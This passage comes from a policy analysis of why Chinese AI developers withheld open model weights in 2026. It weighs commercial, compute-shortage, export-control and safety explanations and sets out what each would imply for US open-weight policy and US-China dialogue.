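| MiniMax | M2.5, 12 February | M2.7, 13 April | 60 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, 27 January | Kimi K2.6, 20 April | 83 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2, 1 December | V4, 24 April | 144 |

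Chinese developers released new models about every two months in the first half of 2026, according to 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026). Several had released models in the same two weeks of February, so they were all likely to be between releases in March. The alarm in early April came about seven weeks after the February releases, when the next round was nearly due. The similar wording is also weak evidence of an order, because almost any company with a late product would tell its customers "we are still improving it and will publish soon".

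The individual cases had different causes. DeepSeek published V4's weights on the day it launched the model, so V4 was late but not withheld. MiniMax withheld M2.7's weights for nearly four weeks, and a shortage of training chips can't explain that because the company was already selling the finished model. But MiniMax was short of servers. The launch drew so much traffic that the company had to limit use at peak hours, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax open-sources self-evolving M2.7 model* (2026). A company in that position can sell exclusive access for a few weeks, then publish the weights and lose little. Fear of what the model could do is a less likely motive, since CIW notes that M2.7 scored below its predecessor on at least one coding test.

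The dates don't rule out a quiet government review that began in March and ended in early April, but a company waiting for a regulator's answer would be unlikely to have announced a publication date, as Z.ai did. The business explanation fits M2.7, GLM-5 Turbo and Alibaba's closed models best. For V4, the best explanation is that the model was finished late.

ChinaTalk was therefore probably right about the motive but too quick to treat the change as permanent. It predicted that even a spectacular V4 would not change the business situation for other developers, yet Z.ai and MiniMax had both published weights again before V4 came out. A forecast by a commenter on the article has held up better than the headline. The commenter called the closures a "first blip" in a slow move, over years, to a mixture of open and closed models.

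### Alibaba opens its top tier

Alibaba was already keeping some flagship models closed before April 2026. The blog Own Your Mind (2026) traces the practice to Qwen2-Max in June 2024. In 2025, Alibaba published the weights of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters but sold Qwen3-Max, which had over a trillion, only as a service. It did much the same in April 2026, when it released three versions of Qwen3.6 within a week and kept the flagship closed.

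China's largest cloud company seems to have made its own decision to withhold its best model. The model would have been an odd choice for the state to guard as a national asset, since Own Your Mind reports that it ranked only twelfth on an independent index that spring, and DeepSeek and Moonshot were publishing strong models at the time. CIW also mentions that Qwen's senior leaders had left before the reported turn towards closed models, which points to a change of strategy inside the company.

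The July talks gave observers a better reason to expect restrictions, but Chinese developers kept publishing weights in the weeks that followed. Alibaba, which took part in the talks, published the weights of Qwen3.8, its first open Max-tier flagship, 37 days after Reuters reported them. Forkast, a technology news site, counts four major Chinese open releases between 27 July and 25 August: Kimi K3, a version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Qwen3.8 and GLM-5.3-Flash.

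These releases show that the talks had not yet produced a working ban, but they are weaker evidence that Beijing had dropped the idea. A company that expected restrictions would have reason to publish first. No public evidence shows that Alibaba hurried its August release for this reason, but if it did, the release was partly a sign of the coming rules.

Competition is a simpler explanation. Lv describes how open models that are nearly as good as closed ones, and much cheaper, put pressure on closed developers. DeepSeek published the official version of V4 Pro on the same day as Qwen3.8 and priced it at less than a seventh of Grok 4.6, a closed American model of similar quality. Moonshot had released Kimi K3's weights two weeks earlier. With alternatives like these available to download, Alibaba had little to gain from keeping Qwen3.8 closed.

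Alibaba's past decisions could not easily have counted against the business explanation, because it can account for both closing the flagship and opening it by assuming that each seemed profitable at the time. Predicting Alibaba's next decision would be a stricter test. If several good open models are available when Alibaba finishes its largest Qwen4 model, commercial reasoning suggests that Alibaba will publish that model too. If Alibaba keeps it closed under those conditions, the suspicion that the company rushed Qwen3.8 out before the rules would become more plausible.

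### Baidu and ByteDance

Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, changed direction twice within a year. Its chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. In February 2025, less than a month after DeepSeek published R1, Baidu said it would open its next models. On 30 June it released ten versions of ERNIE 4.5, the largest with 424 billion parameters. Li told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek how much publishing the best models can help adoption.

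*Beyond DeepSeek*, a December 2025 policy brief from Stanford HAI, cites Baidu's change to open weights as a sign of how far they had spread in China. By then, Baidu had unveiled ERNIE 5.0, which it kept closed. ChinaTalk describes the resulting practice as selling the newest generation and opening older ones.

No known order explains either change. Baidu was under the same content rules when it opened ERNIE 4.5 as when it kept ERNIE 5.0 closed, and officials were praising open source throughout. Li's stated reason for opening also fits Baidu's situation at the time, when DeepSeek had just attracted enormous attention with a free model while Baidu was charging for its own. The case suggests that a Chinese company may stop publishing without having received new instructions. It also shows why it matters which generation a company has published, since someone who saw "ERNIE" on a download page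 in 2026 could easily have concluded, wrongly, that Baidu's best model was open.

ByteDance has kept its main Doubao models closed from the start. According to ChinaTalk, its video model, Seedance 2.0, is also proprietary, as are Kling 3.0, a rival from the video platform Kuaishou, and Tencent's flagship language models. All three companies have large consumer businesses, so they don't need to give away weights to get their models noticed, and they can earn money by putting the models into products people already use.

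There is no public evidence that the state ordered ByteDance to keep its language models closed. Beijing has treated other ByteDance technology as strategically important, such as TikTok's recommendation algorithm in 2020, and ByteDance took part in the July talks. But ByteDance was selling closed models long before those talks, and Tencent also sells closed models.

Forkast mentions an unconfirmed report that ByteDance is training a model with 10 trillion parameters, more than three times the size of Kimi K3. If that model exists and ByteDance never publishes its weights, US officials would learn almost nothing from the decision, though people in Washington would probably find it alarming. ByteDance would very likely keep the model closed whether it wanted revenue, feared misuse or was under a government order. A closed flagship from DeepSeek would be much more informative, because DeepSeek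 has a long record of publishing its weights.

### The missing GLM-5.5

Chinese developers' releases had slowed again by late November 2026. 快科技 wrote on the 22nd that the regular pattern of updates every two months had broken down after September and that Z.ai had gone almost 100 days without a major launch. It blamed a lack of computing power and greater difficulty raising money. It expected Z.ai to release GLM-5.4 the following week and the much larger GLM-5.5 in December.

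Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 for subscribers the next day. The company said that the ordinary API would open after a safety assessment and that a significantly larger model would follow soon, according to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026).

Three days later, Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Business Times, that Z.ai had planned to release that larger model, GLM-5.5, in November, citing two people who said it would have roughly 3 trillion parameters. One of them said Z.ai had since hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new American chip rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai did not immediately comment. Constantin calls GLM-5.4 a stopgap.

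The shortage explanation is clearly the best so far for GLM-5.5. Reports of the missed date come from two anonymous sources, and only one of them blamed the distillation safeguards, but a company that is still training a model has no finished model to withhold.

The episode also shows how a sensible test can give a false alarm. If MOFCOM were refusing licences for models above its proposed limit of 2 trillion parameters without announcing it, officials might expect developers to release smaller models but not their largest ones. In November, Z.ai released a model with 750 billion parameters but not its 3-trillion-parameter model. This fit the expected pattern, but the larger model was apparently missing because its training was unfinished.

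GLM-5.4 is different because Z.ai has finished it and has already kept part of its promise. IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) reports that Z.ai opened the ordinary API on 2 December, nine days after the launch, at the previous model's price. The unchanged price is slight evidence against the business explanation. Other companies can host GLM-5.3, which limits what Z.ai can charge for it, but nobody else has GLM-5.4's weights, so Z.ai could have tried to charge more for the better model. It may, however, want to win customers before raising the price.

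As of 5 December, Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.4's weights for 12 days. It took 14 days to release GLM-5.3's, so the wait is not yet unusual. If it lasts until February while Z.ai sells access to the model to anyone, the promised safety work will become a much less convincing explanation for the delay.

GLM-5.5 may eventually raise the same problem. If Z.ai finishes it after MOFCOM's new catalogue takes effect, the model will need an export licence because of its size. A delay that began with a shortage of computing power could then continue because of licensing, and observers who correctly blamed the shortage in November might keep blaming it after the cause had changed.

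### How often the alarm was right

Only two of these episodes include an alarm about government restrictions specific enough to check. In April, commentators suspected that regulators had told developers to pause, and in July, analysts warned that a regulatory shift might be imminent. Developers published major models within weeks both times, so neither alarm proved correct. In the other episodes, either nobody seems to have blamed Beijing prominently or it is too early to judge.

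Adding the commercial warning of spring 2026, that the open era was ending, would make the record none correct out of three, but this warning is harder to judge. It was wrong about the following summer, yet GLM-5.4 and MiniMax's M4 were both on sale without public weights in early December. If they stay closed and other developers follow, ChinaTalk and CIW will look right, but early.

Two false alarms are very little evidence about how reliable such alarms are. If alarms were right half the time, two in a row would both be wrong 25% of the time. If they were right a fifth of the time, both would be wrong 64% of the time. The record is therefore about 2.6 times as likely under the lower figure, which isn't enough to change a strong opinion. Even that ratio overstates the evidence, because the alarms came three months apart and concerned the same government under much the same policy, which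 makes them closer to one observation than two.

The larger problem is that every case comes from a period when Chinese leaders were encouraging openness. ChinaTalk notes that the five-year plan outline approved in March 2026 included a pledge to promote open-source systems. Xi praised openness at the World AI Conference that summer. Stanford HAI judged that government support had played a substantial role in the growth of Chinese open models, and warned that this support might not last.

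These episodes therefore show how developers behave when the government approves of publishing. They are a reasonable guide to why a single company might withhold a model under those conditions, and the usual reasons have been money and unfinished work. But an industry-wide stop would most likely begin with a change in the government's attitude, and none of these cases shows how developers behave after such a change. Almost all the releases also came before MOFCOM began requiring registration in October 2026. Most of the models were months behind the best American ones, so Beijing had less reason to interfere than it might have with a Chinese model that led the world.

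The list would also miss any model that a developer finished and the state then kept secret. Observers noticed M2.7 and Qwen3.8 because the companies had announced them, and could check the alarms because the weights later appeared. The absence of confirmed secret models is some evidence that they are rare, since former employees and reporters sometimes reveal secrets, but it is much weaker evidence than a long record of announced models would be.

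## What each reading would justify in US policy

US policymakers would care why a Chinese developer withheld a model's weights mainly because the reason affects whether they should let American companies publish the weights of very capable models. US officials have argued about this for years, and both sides use China as evidence. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, one of the main arguments against American limits would become weaker whatever the cause, but most other conclusions would depend on why they stopped.

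### The case against American limits

Opponents of limits on releasing American models' weights argue that hackers would download Chinese models that are nearly as good, so American companies would lose business and the limits would protect almost nobody. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, adds that the world would be less safe if American developers stopped releasing open models, because Chinese models would keep spreading and Americans would lose the chance to supply better-protected ones. The legal site Just Security published a similar argument that export controls may delay rivals but can't determine who leads in AI once people all over the world are adapting open models.

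The other main argument is that American models have to compete for the world's developers. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and so had geostrategic value. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models. A year later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies made the case again in an open letter (Microsoft, 2026), writing that the country's leadership would depend on a strong open ecosystem and not on one frontier model. Nvidia, Microsoft and Dell all sell chips, servers or cloud services needed to run open models, so they would profit from the policy they recommend.

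Several policy researchers agree with them. A Brookings article calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the single greatest potential threat to US leadership in AI, which seems exaggerated because that leadership also depends on chips. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises Congress on China, Luong (2026) argues more carefully that American developers could keep a narrow lead in capability and still lose most of the world's users, and with them the power to set technical standards. By March, programmers had built over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, likewise warns that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

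### Who favours limits

In early 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed one of the most sweeping measures, a bill that would ban importing AI models from China and exporting them there, including open models, according to another Just Security article. Anyone in China can download a file from a public website, so the export ban would in practice stop Americans from publishing weights at all.

Others want limits only on the riskiest models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, with a risk assessment to decide how open each model can be, much as DeepSeek's new policy does. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can help, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes governments for promoting open models while leaving the risks largely unaddressed.

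A separate proposal would bar Americans from using Chinese open models. The Atlantic Council published an argument against this in July 2026, partly on the grounds that American start-ups and scientists regularly use open models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing and did not resume, this dispute would gradually matter less, because the only Chinese weights left to ban would be old ones.

The US government has so far mostly favoured letting developers publish model weights. In a 2024 study, NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, acknowledged that rivals could use American weights to improve their armed forces. But it also warned that restrictions might prompt other countries to restrict open-source systems, and recommended monitoring the risks instead. The Biden administration's short-lived export rule exempted published weights because officials judged that their benefits "currently outweigh"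 the risks.

The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. Under such a rule, if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models' weights, the best open model could stay the same while American closed models improved, and more and more of them would then need a licence.

### What any lasting stop would change

Limits on publishing model weights are futile only while somebody else gives away an equivalent model. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. If Chinese developers published nothing for a year, nobody replaced them and closed models kept improving at the same pace, that gap would grow to 16 to 19 months. An American company that then published a frontier model would give attackers well over a year of progress that they couldn't have got elsewhere.

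This arithmetic depends heavily on whether all the Chinese developers stopped. If DeepSeek alone kept publishing strong models, the futility argument would be nearly as good as before. Whether the developers stopped because they wanted money, lacked chips or had orders makes no difference.

The argument would also weaken slowly, because outsiders could keep using GLM-5.3's weights and try to improve them, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2's. No American limit could take away what people can already do with those weights. For years, then, limits might be effective only for the newest abilities.

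Even if US limits on publishing model weights would work, their supporters would still have to show that publishing the weights does more harm than good. A halt by Chinese developers would support that claim only if danger was the reason for it.

### How the reason changes the policy

| Main reason for the stop | What might end it | Evidence that such weights are dangerous | Reasonable US response |
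|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Publishing pays again | None | No permanent limits based on the stop |
| Shortage | More chips or training data | None | Reassess how well US restrictions work |
| Content regulation | The CAC relents | None about hacking or weapons | Offer American open models abroad |
| Export control | Beijing changes its policy | Little | Offer American open models abroad |
| Military | The PLA no longer needs exclusive use | Little, unless its purpose is known | Gather intelligence and strengthen defences |
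| Safety | Better safeguards or defences | Some | Test comparable American models before release |

If Chinese developers stopped for commercial reasons, they may start again. Mistral resumed publishing its largest model's weights less than two years after it stopped, and a Chinese developer could resume in an afternoon, much faster than Congress could repeal a law. If Congress limited American open weights because Chinese developers had stopped publishing theirs, and Moonshot resumed the following spring, American developers would be unable to respond. A limit that expired when comparable foreign weights appeared would avoid this.

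If Chinese developers stopped for commercial reasons, that would also suggest that giving away expensive models is unprofitable, which would discourage anyone who wants American companies to do it. Hedlin reports that some open-weight developers already struggle to raise capital. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet performance and safety standards. The case for such a subsidy would be stronger if even Chinese developers had given up on free models, although American developers would then also face less competition from free models.

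Chinese export control would give American open models more opportunity to gain foreign users. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares Chinese developers' strategy to Huawei's in telecoms: they give away the weights, sell the products around them and profit from users' dependence. If Beijing kept new weights at home but allowed API access, foreign users would have to rent models from China, keep using old ones or switch to another country's.

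American closed models might not attract many of these users, because Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June. The order was soon reversed, but a Lawfare article argued that the lost trust would be hard to repair, and noted that the Japanese developer Sakana was advertising a model "without the risk of export controls". *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites a Politico report that executives feared the order would undermine the US government's programme for selling American AI abroad. Published weights would reassure these customers better than a contract could, because no government can take the weights back. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for American open weights.

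A Chinese export ban would be weak evidence of whether such a release was safe. MOFCOM says its controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, including AI that creates malicious software by itself, as AsiaOne reported in October. So MOFCOM might refuse a licence because a model is dangerous. But the proposed size limit would also cover models that are useless to hackers. US officials would need to know why MOFCOM had refused a licence before they drew any conclusion about American models.

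Only the safety explanation is evidence that publishing similar weights would be dangerous, and that evidence concerns particular abilities. MiniMax's discovery that M4 could break certain cryptographic schemes is a reason to test whether American models can do the same and to warn people who use those schemes, but not to stop a hospital software company from publishing a model that summarizes medical records. American testers can examine American models directly, so a Chinese developer's fear is most useful for deciding what to test.

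If the fear proved justified, the two governments might have something to negotiate. Hedlin argues that mutual safety standards are easier to agree on when both countries have frontier open-weight models, because both can then make comparable commitments. Once Chinese developers had stopped publishing weights, only American developers would have new releases to give up, and Beijing could reasonably ask why they were still publishing.

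### The costs of misreading

Suppose Z.ai keeps GLM-5.4's weights private only to sell more subscriptions, but officials in Washington think China is mobilizing its AI industry for a conflict. They might blacklist more companies or tighten chip controls. Beijing could retaliate by delaying rare earth exports, as it did in 2025. It could also stop other developers from publishing their weights, which would seem to confirm Washington's mistaken reading.

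Analysts already move quickly from Chinese restrictions to American countermeasures. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, interpreted MOFCOM's July talks as a sign of worry about AI hacking. It concluded that the talks highlighted the need to tighten export controls on chips and to stop China from buying advanced chipmaking equipment. Those measures may be good policy, but someone could equally have recommended them if Beijing had been urging developers to publish everything, on the grounds that Chinese models were spreading too fast. Because the recommendation would fit any reading of Beijing's actions, none of those readings supports it.

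The opposite mistake is to treat a real warning as marketing. Anthropic's caution with Mythos Preview gave defenders time to fix flaws. If a Chinese developer found a new kind of danger and US officials assumed it just wanted to charge more, they would waste whatever time the warning gave them.

A simple rule helps to compare the two mistakes. Let C be the cost of acting when the feared explanation is false, and L the net loss that acting would prevent if it is true. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of the explanation is higher than

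C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose a round of tests on American models costs $5 million and would prevent $5 billion of damage if a Chinese developer had found something dangerous. The tests are worthwhile if the probability of such a finding is above about 0.1%. Suppose also that sanctions would cost $10 billion, mostly through retaliation, and would prevent $20 billion of harm if China were mobilizing. They are worthwhile only if the probability of mobilization is above 50%. In the earlier illustrative case of one flagship sold without weights, the safety explanation had a probability of 1% and the military explanation less than that, which justifies the tests but falls far short of justifying the sanctions.

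These costs are invented, and officials would dispute them. But testing will nearly always cost far less than sanctions and be easier to stop, so justifying it should take much less evidence.

### Assuming that Beijing thinks like Washington

Intelligence analysts use the term "mirror-imaging" for assuming that a rival reasons as one's own side does. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, gave as one example the American failure to predict India's nuclear tests in 1998. India's new governing party had campaigned on acquiring nuclear weapons, but American analysts didn't expect it to go ahead. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

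The same habit could mislead officials about missing weights. Washington restricted Anthropic's models because of their hacking abilities, so American officials might assume that a Chinese restriction has the same cause. FDD describes the July talks as "mirroring" the American order, although Chinese legal scholars had proposed similar controls before it. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote in July that the Trump administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese companies to protect investment in American frontier models. Officials with that commercial concern could make a similar mistake by assuming that Beijing would close its models to protect investment too.

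Beijing has reasons to keep weights open that Washington doesn't share. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's computing capacity, so American companies can serve foreign customers from their own data centres. Zweifel-Keegan argues that China can't afford to do this, and that open weights move the cost of running its models to the countries that use them. Chinese officials might therefore tolerate a risky release that American officials would stop. Luong considers it an open question whether Chinese openness reflects a preference or a lack of chips. If the cause is mostly a lack of chips, a better supply could end the openness without any change in how Beijing views security.

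Chinese officials sometimes have the same worries. AsiaOne reports that Mythos alarmed Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. A Chinese official could therefore fear such a model, want a Chinese version and still see advantages in publishing its weights.

### How Washington could learn more

US testers can learn most about a model with unpublished weights if they can still use it through an API. Their tests would give a lower bound on its abilities, because without the weights they couldn't remove its safeguards or train it further. The developer might also offer the public a weaker version than it uses itself. A high score for hacking wouldn't show that the developer withheld the weights because the model was dangerous, since the developers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 published those models' weights even though both also scored well.

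The Commerce Department's licensing records can help test the shortage explanation, though they don't cover chips inside China. MOFCOM's registrations would be more useful for testing the export-control explanation, but US officials can't see them. State-affiliated media may report successful registrations, as they did for DeepSeek and MiniMax, but are unlikely to report refusals.

Company accounts are better evidence of whether a developer stopped publishing weights for commercial reasons. Z.ai and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, where companies must publish annual results within three months of the end of their financial year, so their 2026 figures are due by the end of March 2027. If a developer's API and subscription income jumps and its margins improve after it stops publishing weights, the business explanation will look stronger. The accounts may also list export licences among the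 risks to the business. But they will be published months after the decisions they describe, and companies are not allowed to disclose state secrets to shareholders. DeepSeek, whose decision to stop would be the most informative to outsiders, has never published accounts in comparable detail.

Intelligence agencies might obtain the order, email or phone call that stopped a release, which nobody could find through an API or a balance sheet. They are also the most likely to discover a model reserved for the PLA. But secret evidence can be wrong, and few people can correct it. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* describes a CNN report, based on sources connected to the US military, that American forces nearly moved to intercept a Chinese vessel in spring 2026 because of false information from an AI system. An agency that uses AI to sort through Chinese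 documents about AI should have people check the originals before anyone acts on a summary.

### Asking Beijing directly

US officials could also ask the Chinese government why the developers stopped. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Economic officials had discussed early warnings of AI threats before the summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese announcement used the term "artificial intelligence", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

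The US-China AI dialogue could be a good place to ask about unpublished weights, because the Chinese ministry that would license their export takes part. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place within the two countries' trade consultations, and that a spokesperson for that ministry, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), announced it. American negotiators could ask whether MOFCOM had refused to license any open release, and whether the reason was the model's size, training data or hacking ability. MOFCOM might refuse to answer or give a false answer, but a specific denial would still be useful, because leaked evidence of a refused licence could later show it to be false.

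Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would help officials interpret a Chinese developer's safety claims, because if they knew which tests the developer had used, they could run them on American models and see whether the developer's results were really alarming. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could prevent even this.

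The incident channel is less suitable. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Quietly keeping a model on a developer's own servers isn't an incident in any ordinary sense, and finding a dangerous ability in testing isn't one either unless the governments agree to report such findings. Each government would have reason to refuse, because a new way of breaking into computers is most valuable to its intelligence services while nobody else knows about it.

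After the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent emphasized a different agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Their officials could agree there that either side may ask why a model has not appeared, and could name the people who would answer.
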